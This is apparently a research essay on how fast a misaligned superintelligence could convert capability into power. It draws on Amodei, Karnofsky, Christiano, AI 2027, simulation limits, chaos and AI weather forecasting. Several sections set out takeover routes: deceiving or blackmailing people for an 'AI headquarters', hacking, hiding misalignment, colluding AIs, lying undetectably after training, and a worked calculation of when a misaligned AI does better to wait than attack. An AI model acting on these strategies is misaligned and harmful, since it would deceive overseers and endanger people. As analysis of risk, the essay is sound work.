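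They also think that people confuse capability with power when they talk about superintelligence. Capability is what a system can do, such as write software or design a molecule. Power is how far it can change the world. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their argument that separating the two undermines the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. A system could be superhuman at designing factories and still have no power to build one if nobody gave it money, land or workers.

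In their view, many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. This is why they say little about self-improving AI, which many other forecasters treat as decisive. They wrote that a breakthrough in AI should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes their inference from the pace of change so far. Its author agrees that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies.

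Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence fits the gradual-failure account better than the fast-takeover account. An AI that gains influence through the economy has to wait for companies and governments to adopt it, but one that builds a weapon in secret needs no customers, so doctors' or lawyers' reluctance to use AI would not slow it down. It would still need someone to give it laboratories and equipment, or a way to take them.

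Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the limits on AI's power should be external, and they call their view a prescription as much as a prediction. People have to maintain those limits. Companies could narrow the gap between capability and power by giving AI agents bank accounts, laboratory equipment and control of robots, and nothing about the technology prevents them from doing so.

### Where more intelligence stops helping

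Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects testing to slow AI down but still expects enormous acceleration. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how quickly it could get things done.

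Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics, meaning the extra output from adding a little more of one ingredient while the others stay fixed. An air force with 50 planes and 40 pilots can fly ten more planes if it hires ten more pilots, but the next pilot adds nothing because there are no planes left. He suggests asking how much more intelligence would help with a task, and what runs out first.

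He lists five factors that might limit what intelligence can achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at their own pace and many experiments have to be done one after another. The second is a lack of data, which holds back particle physicists however clever they are. The third is complexity. In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially, so even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than we can. The fourth is human constraints, including laws and people's habits, and the fifth is the laws of physics.

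These limits would not all apply equally to a hostile AI. Amodei notes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get a result, and that an AI willing to do so is a different problem. An AI planning a takeover would not have to wait for regulatory approval, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

Amodei also expects the limits to hold intelligence back severely at first, but he thinks AI will increasingly find ways around some of them. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or help build the particle accelerator that provides the missing data.

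He guesses that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A small number of people make many of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Some also come much later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. More thought might have saved most of that time.

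He stops at a factor of ten because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. A century of progress in one year would require too many things to go right on the first attempt. Yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which averages at least a century per year, so he cannot be objecting to the pace alone. He expects an unavoidable delay while researchers run experiments and improve their equipment, after which many projects could move forward at once.

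For takeover, this delay matters more than the average pace. Amodei says his predictions are guesses made without a rigorous method, so we can't use his figures to estimate the delay for any particular weapon. But going by those figures, someone can expect a revolution in biology within a decade and still doubt that much of it would arrive in the first year.

Amodei has since become more explicit about the danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats his description of powerful AI, including the warning that the physical world's response time may limit it. He still thinks a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He also says that powerful AI could be only one or two years away, and that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next systems.

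The best counterargument he can find is that the geniuses would have no bodies. He answers that they could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of better ones. He is also unsure that the geniuses would need a physical presence, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. He accepts that experiments take time, but he doesn't accept that this would protect us.

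### Customary and unavoidable delays

To justify an estimate of years, critics who expect slow conversion have to show that some rounds of testing and building must happen in sequence and are both slow and unavoidable. Sokolsky's 30 years would take 360 consecutive rounds of a month each, or 30 of a year each. Neither he nor the other critics count the rounds. They infer the delay from how long people took, but people were often slow for reasons that need not apply to an AI, such as that nobody had thought of the idea or nobody would pay for it. The first COVID vaccines took nine months to win approval, and Amodei thinks regulators could arguably have approved them in about two.

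Laboratory routines can also be slower than they need to be. The commenter who quoted Drexler also quoted a 2018 talk by the biologist Dan Gibson, whose team had built a machine that received DNA sequences by email and made drugs and vaccines from them without human help. Gibson said it did in one or two days what had once taken weeks or months. Cutting each round from a month to two days would shorten 120 consecutive rounds from ten years to eight months.

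But Gibson's machine only makes the molecules. Someone still has to find out what they do, and Amodei says growing cells can take days or weeks and animal experiments months or more, with no obvious way to speed them up. These delays are unavoidable unless a quicker test gives the same information. The nanobot post gives a good reason to expect that a new kind of nanomachine would need some rounds of testing, but much less reason to think each round would be slow. Molecules move quickly, and a well-equipped laboratory might learn a lot about them in an afternoon.

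Every route to a takeover would also have to require these slow rounds of testing and building. The post's author does not think every route does. AIs could take control of human institutions without nanobots, the author writes, by turning people against each other, and AIs much weaker than a superintelligence could probably do it.

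## The case that existing technology is enough

An AI that could win with tools people already have would not need nanobots, so it would not have to wait while someone learned how nanobots fail. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a well-known version of this view in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He sets aside why AIs might turn on people and asks what would happen if they did so together. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

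Karnofsky doesn't think the danger depends on the usual story about superintelligence and advanced weapons, though he takes that story seriously. He imagines AIs that can each do roughly what a person can do working remotely from a computer. They could win because there would be so many of them.

### A very large workforce

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it for a while afterwards. Computer scientists count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing that went into training could then run one copy for

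10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

which is about 317 million years. It could equally run 317 million copies for one year. That is more than a hundred times as many workers as the American armed forces have, reserves included, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky based both figures on a report by Cotra about how much computing human-level AI might need, choosing values that suit an AI arriving around 2036. The report's central estimate of the computing needed to run a copy is about ten times higher than his. Changing only that figure would reduce his total to about 32 million copies, still more than the number of people any army or company employs. Karnofsky notes that using all of the report's central estimates would raise his total.

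If training took a year, the computers used for it could run 317 million copies of the model at once as soon as training ended. Running them would require no new computers or other construction, unlike most ways of turning knowledge into power. However, each copy could do only what a person can do through a screen.

The copies might have the skills of well-paid engineers, scientists and financial traders. Karnofsky expects they could earn money, rent more computers and perhaps grow in number to billions. Their earnings would probably fall as they competed for the same work, but he doesn't discuss this in his short sketch.

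Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by trying to switch off their servers. The AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. They might deceive or blackmail people into renting it for them, or sincerely promise to treat their helpers well after taking over. The property would officially belong to humans, so the authorities might find the danger hard to spot. The AIs might also exploit security holes in a company's servers and fake the records so that they seemed to be working for the company. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

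Keeping human-level AI rare would not necessarily help. A single AI that escaped into such a world would find plenty of computers to rent and hardly any other AIs competing for them. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who described this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

Renting servers, trading shares and hiring people need no new science. But Karnofsky's scenario also includes AIs researching biological weapons, which would require slow laboratory work. He suggests two ways the AIs could overpower the world's armies without that research. They could build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, but that takes factories and time. Or they could hack so many computer systems that everyone else's equipment stopped working, which is the only one of the two that could plausibly be quick.

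### Access and control

Hackers have already done physical damage. The Stuxnet virus, discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no connection to the internet. In 2016 Russian hackers blacked out part of Kyiv, though engineers restored the power in about an hour.

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. The incidents show that current models can get past some real defences, but they don't show that a model could keep control of a system once its owners noticed the intrusion, or use it to gain money, equipment or followers. The AI companies may be easy targets themselves. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents.

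An AI could also seek power through money, more computing power, paid or coerced workers, political influence and automated equipment. A philosopher who examined these routes in 2021 thought that an AI seeking power would find it hard to gain, especially on a large scale. An AI's hacking skill has to be judged against the defences of its time, which other AIs may help to run. An AI that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to a large organisation with the best available tools. Some of what an AI needs is also hard to hide or get quickly, such as a modern chip factory, which costs billions of dollars.

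He also noted that an AI could take over automated factories, laboratories and weapons much more easily than ones that need human crews. Its position would therefore improve as people automated more, which they have strong reasons to do. He compared AI to chimpanzees that scientists had engineered to be cleverer than humans. The scientists might keep the chimps in a laboratory at first. But if the chimps could design a vaccine during a pandemic or plan a winning election campaign, somebody would want to use them, and politicians who refused their help would lose to those who accepted it.

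### A world that AI has already changed

Christiano expects AI to become dangerous by ordinary means before it can build nanotechnology. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*, argues that by the time an AI can decisively overpower people with nanotechnology, other AI systems will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research. In the second case, the AI would face a world with much better science than today's, and perhaps better defences. In his view, Yudkowsky's story describes what would happen if someone were magically given an extraordinarily powerful AI.

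Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides its abilities until it is ready to attack. Christiano replies that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which selects against any system that holds back. He argues that before an AI can develop nanotechnology, people will have seen one do something slightly less impressive. That should give some warning of AI's abilities but much less of its goals, because an AI can do excellent work for its developers while planning to betray them.

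Christiano still agrees with a lot of Yudkowsky's conclusion. He thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humans in an abrupt "coup" that humans have little opportunity to resist. He thinks letting AI control killer robots might bring the coup forward, but by less than a year compared with a world in which AI only does research and development. He expects that AI will probably take years, but possibly only months, to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable.

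If he is right about the robots, a ban on automated weapons would delay an AI by less than a year. He gives no calculation for that figure, which depends on how quickly an AI with no robots could get some.

### The argument from patience

An AI has less need to turn its insight into power quickly if people are already building what it would use. Companies and governments build data centres, robots and automated weapons for their own reasons. As AI becomes better than human staff at running these things, people are likely to let it run them. A misaligned AI could do its job well for years while people willingly kept building at the usual slow pace, and act only when it was sure to win.

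Waiting also has risks for the AI, since people may discover its aims or replace it with a newer system. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of taking over now, and would have a 95% chance in two years if it could keep its position until then. If it has a 5% chance of losing its position each year, the probability that it waits and then succeeds is

0.95² × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

so it does better to wait. If the chance of losing its position is 25% a year, the result is 0.75² × 0.95, or about 0.53, and it does better to attack at once. Good monitoring could therefore provoke an early attack. That would be dangerous, but in this example people would have a 40% chance of surviving it, compared with 5% if they noticed nothing for two years.

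A takeover of this kind would resemble the gradual-failure account for years, as people handed over more and more of the economy and the armed forces. It would then end as suddenly as in the fast-takeover account. People could lose the ability to stop it long before the attack, so even if conversion takes years, they may not be able to use that time to save themselves.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes such a takeover month by month. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems do more and more of its research. The story has two endings, and humanity loses in the "race" ending.

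In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a misaligned AI called Agent-4 by autumn 2027, each thinking 60 times faster than a human. That equals 18 million people thinking at normal speed, far fewer than in Karnofsky's estimate, though each copy is a superhuman researcher. Agent-4 does not try to escape, for reasons Eli Lifland explained in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The leading companies control most of the suitable chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the ones still inside, and the further it spread, the more likely someone would be to notice. An AI that stays can use the company's computers and, as people come to rely on its advice, gain influence over the company and then the government.

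Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. Researchers find signs that something is wrong, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. But the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

In the scenario AI 2027, an AI called Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down. It lobbies officials and gives them excellent advice instead. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues say the plot does not require superhuman persuasion and would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

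Over the next year the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, create special economic zones where AI plans the factories and ordinary rules do not apply. Workers who lost their jobs to AI go there for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, persuade their governments to replace both AIs with a joint successor that secretly serves them. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

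The attack comes about two and a half years after the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. Lifland told AXRP that the AI waits mainly to make sure it has a self-sufficient base. It loses very little by waiting, perhaps a few galaxies that will have drifted out of reach. He also said that the group had not thought much about the exact timing, and that it was slightly odd for the AI to be sure that people won't take back control but not yet sure that it can survive without them. We therefore can't treat the two and a half years as an estimate of how long conversion has to take.

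*AI 2027* also includes much new technology, including insect-sized drones, factory designs generations ahead of ours and the biological weapons themselves. It supports the existing-means view mostly because, in its scenario, people build the AI's factories on request.

The forecasts behind the story have moved in both directions. A note added in November 2025 explained that the forecasters had considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They now track a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues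 estimated that real progress was at about 70–90% of the story's pace. At 75% of that pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, a few months later than a similar milestone in the story.

They also recorded some failed predictions. In the story, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, but it had not done so by mid-2026. The survey they had chosen to measure public concern about AI also showed no increase. All of these checks cover the period before any takeover begins, so *AI 2027* could be nearly right about the pace of progress in programming and still be wrong about whether governments would let an AI run factories and armies.

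### Helpers, rivals and detection

A takeover that relies on people gives them chances to refuse. Anyone an AI has bribed or blackmailed could sell the secret, and a plot that needs thousands of such people would probably leak. The workers in *AI 2027* have ordinary jobs with lawful employers and do not know there is a plot. They are therefore more dependable than Karnofsky's secret allies, but the AI needs governments' permission for this arrangement, and governments could withdraw it.

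In an online debate, one researcher pointed out that Joseph Stalin became a dictator without superhuman intelligence, although his colleagues could in principle have stopped him. The researcher's opponent replied that Stalin had waited a long time, already held high office, and took over a state that other people had built and kept running. The opponent expected a successful AI takeover to look much like that.

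Rival AI systems may be a bigger obstacle. *AI 2027* has one dominant American company, but Lifland said in the AXRP interview that he now thinks a close race is more likely. With several strong companies, the public would probably see something closer to the best AI in existence, and each company's AI could help watch for misbehaviour by the other AIs. No single AI would advise the whole government. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) explores a version of the *AI 2027* story in which two American competitors trail OpenBrain by only a month.

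Karnofsky doubts that competition would protect people, because AIs with different goals from ours might work together against us. He thinks the total strength of AIs compared with humans is what matters. His argument assumes a lot of cooperation among AIs. Lifland thinks misaligned AIs could probably cooperate, depending on how similar their goals were. He also thinks a close race could make things worse, since companies that don't trust each other would feel more pressure to hurry, and a government might rely on one favoured company anyway.

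The AI also has to avoid detection, possibly for years. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a company to covertly take over the world using its AI, and how strongly governments would respond. An AI acting alone would face many of the same difficulties. After a serious incident, governments might recall products, pass laws or even ban some automated systems.

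But people can find a problem without fixing it. If a company catches its AI lying and trains it to stop, the AI may learn to tell only lies that the company can't detect. Later tests would look better even though the AI was as dishonest as before. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid fighting the government until they see a real chance of winning. *AI 2027* is even more pessimistic, because in that story people find the evidence in time but decide that the drawbacks of stopping are too great.

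### Electricity and chips

Cotra pointed out that an AI that killed or disabled most people would lose the workers who keep its computers running. In the same debate about Stalin, the sceptic expected electricity grids to fail within days without people, and the AI to lose power within two weeks at most. He thought an AI that had not already automated the economy might need at least 300 years to recover.

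The other researcher asked him to imagine that everyone had died and the only AI left was one as capable as a brilliant human, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots could collect chips and panels from empty houses and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels can last for 30 years, so the AI would have time to learn how to make new ones. When the sceptic realised that the panel was not connected to the grid, he agreed that the AI could rebuild, though "painfully and slowly".

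An AI might survive without people, but only if a very capable mind can run on about one chip and its robots can repair each other. It would also need almost no human opposition, because large numbers of survivors could look for its solar panels.

The AI might instead keep some people working for it. In one scenario Lifland described on the AXRP podcast, the AI releases a deadly disease and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help. He thought it would be harder to succeed this way than by staying inside the company. The workers would know who had attacked them, and they would still control the power stations and chip factories the AI needed.

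## How far reasoning and simulation can replace experiments

An AI that uses only existing technology can do without laboratory experiments. An AI developing a new weapon or machine has to find out whether its design works, and the fast-conversion view depends on it doing most of this by reasoning and simulation. These methods could fail because the calculation is too large for any computer, because nobody has measured the necessary facts, or because the system is chaotic, so that tiny measurement errors soon ruin the prediction. Extra intelligence helps a lot with the calculation and less with the missing facts. It does little to extend predictions of a chaotic system, although a clever planner may be able to succeed without those predictions.

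### The cost of exact chemistry

Physicists have known the equation that governs ordinary chemistry since the 1920s. In principle, someone could use it to work out how any molecule or material behaves without making it. But the equation describes all the electrons together, so a full solution needs a number for every combination of places they could be. Each electron has three coordinates. If a computer allows ten values for each coordinate, one electron takes 10^3 numbers and N electrons take

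10^(3N)

Storing the wavefunction of helium's two electrons on a grid with ten points along each axis takes a million numbers, which would fit on a phone. Water has ten electrons and takes 10^30 numbers, millions of times more than all the computer storage on Earth could hold. Benzene has 42 and takes 10^126, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Each added electron multiplies the storage needed by a thousand, so a computer a thousand times bigger could handle only one more. Walter Kohn, who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, called this the "exponential wall".

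Chemists still get good answers for water and benzene because they have found ways to avoid most of this work. Kohn won his prize for density functional theory, which replaces the combined description of the electrons with their density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. In 1964 Kohn and Pierre Hohenberg proved that the electron density of a molecule in its lowest-energy state determines the molecule's energy. Nobody has a practical exact formula for calculating the energy from the density. The unknown part covers how electrons avoid each other, and everyone who uses the theory has to approximate it.

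The approximations are worst in some places that matter to a designer. Common versions miss much of the weak attraction between molecules that have no chemical bond, so chemists add corrections, which they often fit to measurements. The common versions also misjudge reaction barriers, the energy that molecules need before they will react, often by several kilocalories per mole. The speed of a reaction depends exponentially on its barrier, so an error of E in the barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of

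exp(E / RT)

Here R is the gas constant and T is the temperature, and at room temperature RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole. An error of one kilocalorie per mole makes the prediction wrong by a factor of five, and an error of four makes it wrong by a factor of about 850. With an error that large, a designer could easily pick a reaction that hardly happens over one that works.

More accurate methods exist, but their cost rises much faster with the size of the molecule.

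| Method | Growth in cost with N electrons | What a computer 1,000 times faster adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution on a grid | 10^(3N) | One electron |
| Coupled cluster, a standard high-accuracy method | N^7 | A molecule 2.7 times larger |
| Density functional theory | N^3 | A molecule 10 times larger |

The table suggests that extra hardware is nearly useless for accurate work, but clever algorithms have done much better than hardware alone. In 2013 Christoph Riplinger, Frank Neese and colleagues used a close approximation to coupled cluster to calculate the energy of crambin, a small protein with 644 atoms. They avoided most of the computation by using the fact that electrons far apart hardly affect each other. The head of a company that is trying to build molecular nanotechnology was far off when he said in an online debate that helium was the biggest thing anyone could simulate with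 computation that scales as N^7.

A superintelligence would probably find more shortcuts of this kind. It might also use a large quantum computer, which could represent the electrons much more compactly because its parts obey quantum physics. But someone would have to build that computer, and it would not make every such problem easy.

Simulating how molecules move takes even more computing than calculating their energy once. A simulation based on quantum calculations has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). Simulating a protein that takes a millisecond to fold therefore takes 10^12 steps. At one second of computing per step, the simulation would run for nearly 32,000 years.

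### When a rough answer is good enough

Designers rarely need an exact answer, because they can choose to build things whose behavior is easy to calculate. The head of the nanotechnology company accepted this for some machine parts. If the parts are large, rigid and slow enough, no chemical bonds break or form while they move, and a mechanical model that needs much less computation is enough. He did not think such a model would be enough for the chemical reactions that make the parts.

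A rough calculation can also narrow down the candidates for testing. Suppose a chemist has 10,000 possible designs, of which 100 work, and screening with the calculation keeps 80 of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, which is 495. About one in seven of the remaining 575 designs works, so a laboratory that tests one design at a time would need about seven tests, on average, to find a good one, instead of about a hundred.

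That is a big saving, but it doesn't always shorten the project. A laboratory that could test several hundred designs at once would almost certainly find a good one in its first round without any calculation. Screening reduces the number of successive rounds mainly when good designs are so rare that the laboratory would otherwise fail repeatedly. Good designs may well be that rare for a complicated new machine, but rough calculations are also less reliable for unfamiliar things.

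Electronics engineers already combine fast, rough calculations with slow, careful ones. Nvidia, the chip company, described an AI tool that cut one calculation from three hours to three seconds and was 94% accurate. An engineer can use a tool like that all day to try out ideas, but she would still run the slow version before paying for hardware that takes weeks to arrive.

### What AlphaFold needed

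Protein folding once looked like a problem too large for any computer. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If the chain has 100 links and each can take three positions, there are 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A computer checking a trillion shapes a second would need about a billion billion times the age of the universe to try them all.

Theorists had even proved that simplified versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. But researchers didn't need to solve every case, because evolution has already selected chains that fold easily, many of them in less than a second.

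DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape directly, without simulating folding in femtosecond steps. In 2020 it competed in CASP, where teams predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental result. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best team's was 2.8. DeepMind later released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

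John Jumper and his colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 with seven. Experimenters had measured these structures one by one, mostly by firing X-rays at crystals. The archive's managers have used a figure of about $100,000 per structure, which puts the total cost at around $17 billion. AlphaFold 2 also compares a protein with related ones from other species, and its accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 relatives to compare.

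Supporters of fast conversion can reasonably point out that experts had the same archive as AlphaFold 2. That program, though far short of superintelligence, used the archive to make more than a thousand predictions for every measured structure. Other archives may hold answers people haven't noticed, and a superintelligence could read them all in its first week. AlphaFold 2 is also a reason to doubt any argument that a problem is hopeless because its worst cases are hopeless.

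Their critics can reply that the experiments came first and took half a century, and that no such archive exists for machines nobody has built. Even with AlphaFold 2, researchers still need to measure protein structures. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data in 2024 and found that most matched well, but some were wrong even when the program assigned them very high confidence.

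An AI might make up for a shortage of measurements by training on calculations. Chemists already train fast models on the results of slow quantum calculations. The head of the nanotechnology company described one that learned only from crystals but was very good at modeling liquids and gases. But the calculations contain approximations, and he argued that without experiments nobody could tell which approximations fail for the reactions his field needs. Archived papers would not settle the question, since some of them report results that other laboratories can't reproduce.

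He compared the problem to guessing how many fingers he was holding up behind his back. A team of 10,000 geniuses could think about it for a billion years and still have to guess. His opponent in the debate, who had proposed the team, thought it had perhaps a 40% chance of designing molecular nanotechnology with no useful experiments.

The behaviour of a pure chemical follows from a known equation, and people measure it when the calculation would take more computing power than anyone has. Better algorithms could therefore make some of these measurements unnecessary. Biology has more facts that no equation determines. Which molecules sit on the surface of a human lung cell is partly an accident of evolution, and the impurities in a particular bottle of reagent depend on who filled it. If nobody has recorded these facts, an AI has to find someone to observe them.

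### How far ahead anyone can predict

In a chaotic system, even a nearly perfect calculation soon fails. Suppose a forecast starts with a small error δ. After a time t, the error has grown to about δe^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. Let a be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The forecast stops being useful when δe^(λt) reaches a, and solving for t gives the prediction horizon

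t = (1/λ) ln(a/δ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day, and 1/λ is about 2.9 days. Data that are ten times more accurate reduce δ to a tenth and extend the forecast by 2.9 × ln 10 days, or about 6.6 days. Data that are a million times more accurate extend it by only about 40 days.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) used this to argue that some abilities have a ceiling that no amount of intelligence can raise, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Their main example is the weather. They say that after about ten days, a detailed simulation is less accurate than the historical averages for that place.

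Real weather may be even less predictable than the formula suggests, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes two days to double at its present size, one day at half that size, half a day at a quarter, and so on. Halving the starting error then adds one day to the forecast, halving it again adds half a day, and even perfect data would add no more than two days. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) derives a strict limit of this kind, and cites evidence that small errors do grow much faster in an American global forecasting model. Budanur and Kantz (2022) found a similar upper limit in simulated fluids in *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations*. The physicist Palmer (2024) writes in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that there seems to be a fixed limit to how far ahead one can forecast,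 however small the initial uncertainty.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. The fastest-growing errors in the atmosphere are often in its smallest movements, such as gusts of wind, which may not matter to someone forecasting a storm's path. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* explains that λ may be irrelevant when the initial error is fairly large, as it usually is in practice.

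Forecasting programs have followed some simple chaotic systems for as long as 24 Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time (1/λ) is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. At that rate, a forecast of this length needs starting data accurate to about one part in 26 billion. Weather stations can't take measurements that precise, although a computer can generate such data for a test.

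Heninger (2023) worked out another example, a simplified pinball table with three round bumpers. Each bumper has a radius R of 2 cm, and they stand a distance L of 5 cm apart. A small error in the ball's path grows by a factor of at least 2L/R, or 5, at every bounce. If the player places the ball to within the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, the error after 12 bounces is

5^12 × 10^-10 m ≈ 2.4 cm

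which is larger than the bumper's radius, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit it. A player accurate to a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Being a million times more precise would give a superintelligence eight or nine more.

### The hurricane forecasts of 2026

Weather forecasting is also an example of how much AI can improve predictions of a chaotic system. Google DeepMind published a new hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), and the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared it with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September.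 The model predicted storms' paths up to 30% more accurately at five days, and their strength about as accurately.

This is a large improvement for the field, and much of it came from learning more from the available records, so human forecasters had not reached the limit of accuracy. But it amounts to about one extra day of forecasting, which is what a 30% reduction in errors would gain if errors doubled every two days. Forecasting a month further ahead this way would take about thirty such improvements, even if the atmosphere had no fixed limit on how far ahead it can be predicted.

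AI weather models are not good evidence about where that horizon is. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* reports a study by Selz and Craig, who found that such models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, the growth of tiny disturbances into large ones, so they could make the weather look predictable much further ahead than it is.

### Steering instead of predicting

Good pinball players keep the ball where its path is predictable instead of predicting twelve bounces. Heninger observes that they catch it with the flippers and send it up ramps, away from the bumpers. When *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* appeared on LessWrong, a commenter similarly replied that an AI asked to solve a problem would look for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

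An agent can also control a chaotic system by correcting it repeatedly. If errors double every two days and the agent pushes the system back towards the intended path once a day, errors grow by a factor of only about 1.4 between corrections, and the agent never needs a forecast longer than a day. Sometimes it can remove the chaos altogether. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which swings chaotically but stands upright if someone vibrates it fast enough.

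The same post objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally to people, who plan successfully in a chaotic world all the time. Anyone claiming that chaos protects us would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the useful predictable patterns, and that every route to a takeover depends on something nobody can predict or control. The first claim looks false, given the hurricane forecasts.

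Steering needs more than intelligence, though. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) explains that corrections must arrive faster than the errors grow and act on the same kind of thing that causes them. An AI therefore needs sensors, some way to act, and continued access to both. It can make corrections if it talks to the same official every morning, but not if it sends one cleverly worded email and then loses contact.

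Some parts of the brain seem to be chaotic over less than a second, so complete control of a person would take corrections at least that often, some of them perhaps on the scale of atoms. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that a superintelligence may be worse at manipulating people than many expect, since it could not test messages on a precise simulation of someone. It dismisses stories in which a few words from an AI start a long chain of events ending in nanofactories. But manipulation does not always require a precise simulation, since con artists manage without one. The paper also accepts that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos, and considers it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

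Chaos is probably a smaller obstacle to inventing things than to predicting politics or war. The molecules in a pan of water collide chaotically, but people can predict when the water will boil because boiling depends on averages over an enormous number of molecules. Most engineering depends on averages in the same way. A superintelligence designing a new machine would usually be limited more by the amount of computation required and the lack of measurements than by chaos.

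### Whether better judgement saves experiments

An AI that can't avoid experiments might still need fewer of them because it chooses them better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), an early direct test of this, gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They only designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one for everybody, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip, with one experiment at a time, so the test measured how well people and models used successive rounds of experiments.

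Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same quality of result 2.3 times as efficiently, which would cut 40 hours of experiments to about 17. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

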